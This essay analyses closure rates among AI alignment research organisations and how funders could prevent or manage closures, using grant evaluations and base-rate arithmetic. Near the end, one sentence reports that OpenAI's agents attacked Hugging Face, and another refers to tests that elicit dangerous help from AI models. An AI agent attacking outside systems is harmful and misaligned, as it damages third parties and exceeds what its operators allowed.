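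Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, had to close for lack of funding, according to *Arkose is closing*. It recruited and advised people rather than doing research, so it isn't in the tally. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many early projects, is also closing. *Closing the LTFF* sets out a plan to distribute its remaining money, with part going to the Transformative AI Fund's first grants.

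Funding probably explains part of the low closure rate, but the tally can't show how much. If it explains a large part, the rate reflects recent donors more than the groups themselves, and it would poorly predict closures in a period when donors had less to give.

### Hiring by AI companies

Competition for staff should make closures more common. A four-person group that loses two researchers to an AI company may not be able to replace them. The tally doesn't show this, but the effect would be easy to miss because a group needs only about two staff to count as active. A group that fell from eight people to two would still count as a survivor.

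Testing the explanation properly would require knowing where people went when they left each group, and whether groups that lost more staff to companies were more likely to close. Existing job databases have too few end dates for this.

Company teams don't necessarily last longer than nonprofits. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI reassigned the team's seven members to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which is different from technical alignment research. Still, a nonprofit that let seven people go would probably close, while OpenAI gave them other jobs. Counting closures of organizations but not of teams therefore makes work inside companies look more stable than it is.

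### Research that new models overtake

AI models change quickly, and a research agenda can become outdated before a group finishes it. Searing found a similar problem among the mental health nonprofits. Two of the four that had closed or nearly closed had been trying to influence a specific law or regulation. When the legislation failed or changed, the organization either disappeared or re-formed around a related aim.

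This suggests that alignment groups will change course more often than they close. If a new model easily passes every test a group has written, the group's staff still know how to write harder ones. A group formed only to explain one kind of model would have more trouble adapting. The tally's one change of mission and three conversions fit this explanation, but the conversions fit a simpler one just as well, which is that this kind of work now has customers.

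Organizational theory does not clearly predict which groups should suffer most. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's review of the theory, generalists do better when change is drastic but slow, and specialists do better when it is fast but not very drastic. When change is both fast and drastic, every kind of organization has difficulty. AI research seems closest to that case, which makes the low closure rate slightly more surprising.

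### Failures that everyone can see

People in the field may believe that closures are common because the groups that close tend to announce it. *Arkose is closing* reports that the group had spoken to 311 professionals and that 78% of them thought the first call had sped up their move into safety research. Comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* describe what went wrong with its funding. Most charities that close leave much less information, and few of those that drop off the tax lists even have a termination report in the digitized records.

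Publicity could make closures seem more common than they are. It should also make the tally more complete, since someone would probably mention it if a well-known group with paid staff closed. But new groups can close unnoticed much more easily, and the outcomes of many groups in Catalyze Impact's first cohort are unknown.

### Whether any comparison is fair

One objection is that alignment research is too unusual for any of these reference classes. Its organizations depend on a few very rich donors, compete for staff with some of the world's most valuable companies, and work on a problem that may look completely different in three years. The national nonprofit rates include groups such as parent-teacher associations, which have none of these features.

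The objection is partly right. Kim and colleagues distinguish community nonprofits from "Schumpeterian" ones, which aim to disrupt or change a field and often have wealthy backers from the start. The name refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote about how new businesses destroy old ones. One of their examples is ProPublica, which publishes investigative journalism. Many alignment groups are more like this type than like a typical charity.

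Only about 10% of new nonprofits hope to grow rapidly, so national closure rates mostly describe the other 90%. Kim and colleagues also say that researchers don't know what share of new nonprofits become Schumpeterian. There may therefore be no data on the most suitable reference class for alignment organizations.

But rejecting every comparison would also rule out the claim that alignment organizations are unusually fragile, because that claim is itself a comparison. Many causes of closure, such as not having enough money to pay staff, also apply to organizations in any field.

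It also isn't necessary to accept a reference class completely or reject it completely. A base rate can count as a limited amount of evidence, to combine with the field's own record. If the base rate is $h_0$ and someone thinks it is worth as much as $n_0$ organization-years of direct observation, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{h_0 n_0 + 1}{n_0 + 112}.$$

Suppose one person thinks alignment groups resemble new nonprofits and starts with an annual closure rate of 4%, while another thinks they resemble startups and starts with 10%. Both give their starting rate as much weight as 50 organization-years of data. After adding the tally, their estimates are 1.9% and 3.7%. If they also believe the tally is missing five groups that closed after two years and left no trace, the estimates rise to 4.7% and 6.4%.

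Someone who considers the field very unusual should give the base rate less weight. If the base rate counts as only ten organization-years of evidence, the same two people estimate 1.1% and 1.6% without the forgotten groups, and 4.8% and 5.3% with them. They nearly agree in both cases, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many groups the tally has missed.

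## What funders can do

Funders can try to keep alignment organizations open, or they can try to keep the research, staff and knowledge in use when an organization closes. Longer grants and larger reserves can help organizations stay open. But some will close even if those measures work well, because a small risk adds up across many groups. If 20 groups each have a 5% chance of closing in a given year, and the closures are independent, the chance that at least one closes is

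$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The table gives the same calculation for lower risks, assuming that nobody replaces the groups that close.

| Yearly risk for each group | At least one of 20 closes in a year | At least one closes within five years | Average number closed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | 8.0 |

A funder that halved each group's yearly risk of closing from 5% to 2.5% would have done extremely well, but at least one of the 20 groups would still close in about 40% of years. If closures cluster because groups share funders, more years will have no closures, but a few will be much worse.

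### Longer grants with fewer restrictions

A group that depends on one-year grants risks losing its funding every year, while one with three-year grants faces that risk a third as often. If the grant is also unrestricted, the group can spend it on whatever it needs, including an accountant or a fundraiser.

How many closures longer grants prevent depends on why funders refuse to renew. Suppose a group has a single funder, which turns down 10% of renewals, and the group closes if it is turned down. If the funder is no more likely to refuse after three years than after one, replacing one-year grants with three-year grants raises the group's chance of passing every renewal in six years from 53% to 81%. But reasons for refusing may build up over time, so that a funder that would drop 10% of its groups each year would instead drop 27% after three years. In that case the chance is 53% with either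 grant length, and longer grants only delay the closures.

Longer grants should help most when funders turn groups down for temporary reasons, such as a bad year for their investments. They do much less for a group whose research isn't working.

Multi-year grants also commit money to groups that the funder would otherwise have dropped. A funder that makes annual grants of $1 million to each of ten groups might drop one after the first year and another after the second. Three-year grants would pay those two groups an extra $3 million, out of a total of $30 million.

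In 2016 the Ford Foundation began BUILD, a large program that gave social justice organizations five years of flexible support, including money to strengthen the organizations themselves. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 289 recipients and got 110 usable responses. Of those who responded, 85% said their organization was more financially resilient than before BUILD, and 76% said the grant had helped them win money from other funders. Only 4% said that other funders had given BUILD as a reason not to support them, which is weak evidence against the concern that a big grant drives other donors away.

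These are recipients' opinions, in an evaluation that Ford commissioned, and about a quarter of the respondents were still waiting to hear whether Ford would fund them again. The evaluators had no control group and couldn't separate the effects of BUILD from those of other long, flexible grants that some recipients had. Recipients with a second BUILD grant were the most likely to say that the program had greatly helped their work (91%, compared with 77% of those still waiting), but Ford may have renewed the grants of organizations that were already doing well.

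The survey shows very little about whether organizations close when Ford's money stops, mainly because only five respondents knew they would get no more of it. Organizations that had already closed also couldn't answer the survey.

MacKenzie Scott's gifts provide better evidence because there is a comparison group. Scott has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations, with no restrictions or spending deadline. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits that had similar budgets, fields and sources of income. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's reserves could cover twice as many months of spending as the median comparison organization's.

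Much of that difference in reserves could be unspent money from the gift itself. The median gift was 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year, or about nine months of spending. Even the organizations that received their gifts in 2020 had typically spent only 60% of the money by the summer of 2024.

Scott's team also looked for stable finances and experienced leaders when choosing recipients, and the comparison group wasn't matched on either. The median organization in the survey had 50 staff and a budget of $7 million, so it was much larger than a typical alignment group. (The Center received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.) Large unrestricted gifts probably leave organizations financially stronger, but neither evaluation gives a closure rate, so they can't show how many closures such gifts prevent.

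Ford has since ended BUILD. According to Devex's *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn’t*, the foundation plans to include flexible support in most of its grantmaking instead.

### Reserves

Reserves protect a group from gaps between grants. Raising them from three months of spending to nine usually gives a group that loses a funder enough time to apply to several others and wait for their answers.

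For a group that spends $750,000 a year, the extra six months cost $375,000. Doing the same for 20 such groups would cost $7.5 million, which could instead pay for one more group of that size for ten years. The money isn't lost if nobody needs it, but it doesn't fund any research while it is in the bank.

People who expect very powerful AI within a few years may think that delay does too much harm. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that money is worth more to organizations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. This is a reasonable argument against large endowments but a weaker one against six months of reserves, since a group that has to lay off its researchers during a funding gap also loses time, and rebuilding the team could take longer than the gap lasted.

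BUILD's effect on reserves is hard to judge because the evaluators could get suitable accounts from only 22 organizations. Reserves grew at 17 of them and shrank at five. The mean rose by four months of spending but the median by only 0.9, so a few large increases account for much of the rise in the mean. Still, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues describe one case where the savings clearly mattered. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organization, had built up a reserve with its BUILD grant. When donations fell early in the pandemic, the reserve let it keep its staff until funders started giving again in the summer of 2020.

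The evidence closest to alignment research comes from biomedical labs that depend on the R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) studies labs whose grant runs out before its renewal arrives. It cites Tham's earlier finding that spending collapses at labs with a single R01 until the renewal comes through, but falls only modestly at labs with more than one. These funding gaps account for about 5% of the cases in which research staff in the sample had no US job.

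Funding gaps of more than 90 days had no stronger effect than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the damage happens early. Researchers have rent to pay, so a renewal that arrives in the fourth month may come too late to keep them. A nonprofit with one funder and no reserves is in a worse position than these labs, which belong to universities that don't shut down when one grant is late.

Funders can discourage saving without meaning to. If a foundation gives a group less because it has money in the bank, a sensible director will spend that money before applying again. A funder that wants its grantees to hold six months of reserves should say so, pay for the reserves, and not subtract them from the next grant.

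### Early notice

Telling a group early that its grant won't be renewed costs the funder almost nothing, so it is probably the cheapest way to prevent closures that nobody intended. A group with one funder and three months of reserves has three months to find another funder if it learns this when its grant ends, but a year if it learns nine months earlier.

Ford's experience shows how easily a foundation can fail at this even when it intends to do it. The BUILD team aimed to discuss future funding at least a year before each grant ended. But in early 2024, 56% of the organizations that had received their first grant in 2019 still hadn't heard about future funding, even though their grants were due to end that year. The share of recipients who said that uncertainty about future funding had disrupted their planning rose from 25% in 2021 to 38% in 2024.

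Dwyer-Voss and colleagues quote a manager at Fern, an environmental group, who said it had helped to know from the beginning that there would be no more BUILD money. The grant was about 10% to 15% of Fern's budget. The former president of an organization for restaurant workers, where BUILD paid for about 20% of the budget, said they hadn't had enough time to find out whether the money would continue, so they couldn't decide whom to hire. An alignment group that gets 80% of its income from one foundation would find the same uncertainty much harder to manage.

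A funder that decides nine months earlier has less evidence and may give up on a group just before its best result. Researchers who hear that the money is ending may also leave for other jobs immediately, which could close the group sooner. The funder could reduce that risk by offering a bonus to people who stay until the end of the grant.

A departing funder can also help by giving a reason that the group can show to other donors. If the funder is leaving because its own priorities have changed, it can say so publicly. Otherwise, other donors may assume it has found a problem with the research, much as a donor misread the delay over AI Safety Support's application.

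### Fiscal sponsors and shared administration

A fiscal sponsor can protect a new group from missed tax filings and payroll mistakes and save it the months it takes to set up a charity, but it does not protect the group from losing a major grant.

Sponsors usually charge a percentage of income. At a fee of 8%, a group with a $500,000 budget would pay $40,000 for accounting, insurance and legal work that might cost $80,000 if it operated alone. At $1 million the two costs would be equal, and a larger group would save money by becoming independent. The time a sponsor saves may matter more than the money, because in a group of four or five people a researcher often does the paperwork.

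The evidence that sponsorship prevents closures is indirect. Charitable registration and other signs of outside recognition seem to protect young organizations, and a project under an established sponsor gets some of that recognition immediately. But sponsors might accept only the more promising projects, so a low closure rate among sponsored projects wouldn't prove that sponsorship helped.

Sponsorship can also make closures easier to manage. When a sponsored project ends, the sponsor can still pay the last bills, keep the records and pass on equipment. AI Safety Support's charity, for example, planned to keep supporting several other projects after its own work stopped in 2023. But if a sponsor fails, all its projects have to find a new home at the same time. Before joining a sponsor, a group should find out whether it keeps each project's money separate and how quickly the project could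 leave.

### Funders who decide independently

Several funders protect a group only if their money comes from different places and they make up their own minds about it.

According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, out of about $554 million from all the funders the bulletin lists. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 are about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of $1.78 billion in total. Coefficient Giving's share would then fall from 72% to 56%, and the donor concentration index for the whole field would fall from about 0.54 to 0.38. These figures are very rough, since many are guesses and some of the money is counted twice. They cover policy and training as well as alignment research.

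Some of the new funders distribute money from existing ones. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, gets its initial funding from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. It could still help because it plans four grant rounds a year, and its first allows only two months between the application deadline and the recommendations. A group that misses one round would have to survive about three months until the next, rather than a year.

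Manifund, a platform for funding projects, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who can make grants without anyone else's agreement. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows about different projects. The post is an appeal for donations, but the argument is plausible, particularly for new groups that a large foundation hasn't noticed.

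Regrantors judge projects separately but depend on the same pot of money, so if Manifund's donors stopped giving, all 13 might have to stop too. Coefficient Giving has the opposite problem. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. That makes the money safer, but if those donors follow the advice of the same grantmakers, one negative judgment could still end most of a group's funding.

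Independence also creates extra work, because several funders have to investigate the same group and the group has to answer them all. Funders could share facts, such as accounts and references, while keeping their opinions to themselves until each has decided. This would save some of the work without encouraging them to copy each other.

### Do nonprofits close too rarely?

All these measures are based on the assumption that survival is good, but some groups ought to close. As EconLog (2008) argued, a higher exit rate could mean that money was moving to better nonprofits. A reader added that charities tend to survive even after achieving their goals, by changing what they do. The March of Dimes, for example, was founded to fight polio and moved on to other diseases once polio was largely beaten.

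The argument has some force in alignment research, where experienced people are scarce. If four of 20 equal-sized groups each produced a quarter as much useful work as each of the others, moving their people and money to groups as good as the other 16 would increase the field's output by about 18% without extra spending. A less productive group that patient funders support for years therefore uses people and money that could produce more elsewhere, even if it does no harm.

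But a funder first has to identify the weak groups. Suppose 20 out of 100 groups are weak, and the funder's reviews identify 70% of the weak ones but also fail 20% of the good ones. If the funder closed every group that failed, it would close 14 weak groups and 16 good ones. Reviews would have to be much more accurate for this to be a good policy. If they identified 90% of the weak groups and failed only 5% of the good ones, the funder would close 18 weak groups and four good ones.

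Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to reality. It can take years to learn whether theoretical research was worth doing, and a funder may have only a few days to assess it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says a new grantmaker is likely to direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. If all of that went to $1 million grants, the grantmaker would have between two and seven working days for each. Many grants are much bigger, which leaves more time for each one but also makes mistakes more expensive.

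A funder's record of successes may also fail to show whether the research it funded was good. Manifund counts its first grant to Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, as one of its best. It estimates that its $143,000 would have grown 53-fold if grants worked like investments. But the estimate is based on a later grant from Coefficient Giving, so it mostly shows that another funder also liked the group. Funders with the same blind spots can agree for years and still be wrong about the research.

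A funder that has examined a group closely and found the work poor should stop supporting it. Trying to raise the overall closure rate is different, because it would close many good groups if reviews are unreliable. Ending a grant gradually makes errors less harmful, because it gives a funder with a different opinion time to step in.

### When a group closes

A final grant can pay people to finish papers, organize code and data, and write down what didn't work. Keeping two researchers for three months, at $150,000 a year each, would cost $75,000. Legal work and data storage might add $25,000, for a total of $100,000, or about seven weeks of spending for a five-person group. This seems cheap compared with paying another group to spend a year repeating an experiment that had already failed.

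Money for closing a group has to be in place before a crisis, because a director trying to save the group will usually spend the last of its cash on next month's salaries, leaving nothing for writing up the research. A funder could promise a final grant at the start, on the condition that the group uses it only for closing.

Funders and groups should also agree in advance on who will get the data and code if the group closes. Most of it can go into a public archive, but another organization would have to look after anything that can't, such as tests that show how to get dangerous help from an AI model. If the group has a fiscal sponsor, the agreement needs to include the sponsor, which may legally own the data and code.

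When the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, one of its staff compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar organization and published an account of what had gone wrong. Innovators Magazine's *Cause of death?*, by the consultant Tim Mueller, proposes making such disclosures routine. Closing nonprofits would have to explain why they were closing in at least 500 words, a public database would collect the reasons, and research institutions could keep the records.

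An honest 500-word explanation of why a research agenda failed could be very valuable to the next person who thinks of it. Honest explanations are hard to get because the founders will probably be looking for jobs or grants from the people who read them. Mueller also warns that organizations can present a forced closure as a noble choice. Explanations of technical failures are likely to be more candid than explanations of quarrels between founders, and they are also more useful to other researchers.

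A merger can keep a team together when its organization can't continue, or when the team could do more as part of a larger one. Timaeus has merged with Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, according to Manifund. Nothing suggests that Timaeus was in trouble. The tally listed Timaeus as active because it was in the March 2026 directory. Counting the merger raises exits from four to five, or about 4.5% a year, and leaves closures unchanged.

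Mergers, however, can make the field more likely to lose both groups' work at once. If two separate groups each have an independent 5% chance of closing in a year, the chance of losing both is only 0.25%. After a merger, a single closure would end both teams' work. The merged group may be less likely to close because it is larger, but a new director could also drop one of the research agendas even if the group stays open. Funders who pay for a merger should at least ask what will happen to the smaller group's research.

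Small grants to individuals may help staff most. In 2023 a Manifund regrantor paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, so that he didn't have to spend the time applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI about a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. A $25,000 grant supported Joseph Bloom for six months as an independent researcher. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

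These examples show how little money it can take to keep someone in the field between jobs, but not how often such grants succeed, because Manifund chose examples that turned out well. Evidence from biomedical labs suggests that the money needs to arrive within weeks. If a fund took four months to decide, most of the people it offered grants to would already have left the field.

### New groups from old ones

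People from closed groups may start new ones, and there is some evidence that closures lead to foundings in the nonprofit sector as a whole. In *Connecting founding and dissolution*, Mayer (2025) tested whether a closure creates an opportunity for someone else, using data on counties across the continental United States from 2010 to 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of dissolutions in a county predicted a 1.5% higher founding rate (confidence interval 0.72% to 2.31%).

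The link seems real but small. In a county where 200 nonprofits would otherwise open, about three more would open. County totals can't show who started the new organizations, or whether they did the same kind of work as the ones that closed. Some of the link could also come from paperwork. The period includes the purge of June 2011, and if an active group lost its exemption and reapplied, the data may have counted it as one dissolution and one founding.

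Funders of alignment research shouldn't expect replacements for organizations that close to appear by themselves. When a group with rare skills closes, there may be few other people who could do its work, and those people may already have good jobs at AI companies.

Funders could make it easier for former colleagues to start again after their organization closes. A team that has worked together has got past some of the difficulties that make new organizations fragile. One closure isn't a reason to reject the founders, but a funder should ask what they would do differently, because the team may bring its old problems along. After AI Safety Support stopped, its head moved to Ashgro, which provides fiscal sponsorship to AI safety projects. Someone who has run out of money while waiting for a grant decision probably understands what small groups need from a sponsor.

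### What alignment funders do now

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is giving longer and much bigger grants to groups it trusts. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for Resolution is the largest it has ever made for AI safety.

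Smaller applicants may get shorter commitments. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which had a January 2026 deadline, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year, typically for one or two years. Alignment research is a separate program, so its grants may have different terms.

Decisions have become faster as well. Most grants now need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute meant to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions should mean fewer gaps between grants and fewer groups closing while they wait. They may also make it harder to tell which groups should have closed.

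The announcement describes how Coefficient Giving is encouraging groups to ask for larger budgets, more computing power and higher salaries. It doesn't discuss reserves or what would happen to a group whose grant ended. Some grants may include money for reserves anyway, but higher spending will make a reserve of any given size run out sooner.

Redwood had about ten staff in 2025, and its new grant averages roughly $35 million a year. If its spending grew to that level, it would need $17.5 million to hold six months of reserves. Replacing the grant would be even harder. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists only three other funders that expect to give more than $35 million in total in 2026: Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so Redwood might hesitate to depend on a foundation that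 owns a large stake in OpenAI.

BUILD's recipients had a milder version of this problem. Its median grant covered only 18% of the recipient's budget, yet by 2024, 30% of respondents said the growth it had paid for couldn't continue after the grant, up from 16% in 2021. An alignment group that triples in size on one foundation's money is taking a bigger risk. The best time to discuss what happens when the grant ends is before the group hires the new staff, when it can still spend some of the money on computing or short contracts instead of permanent salaries.
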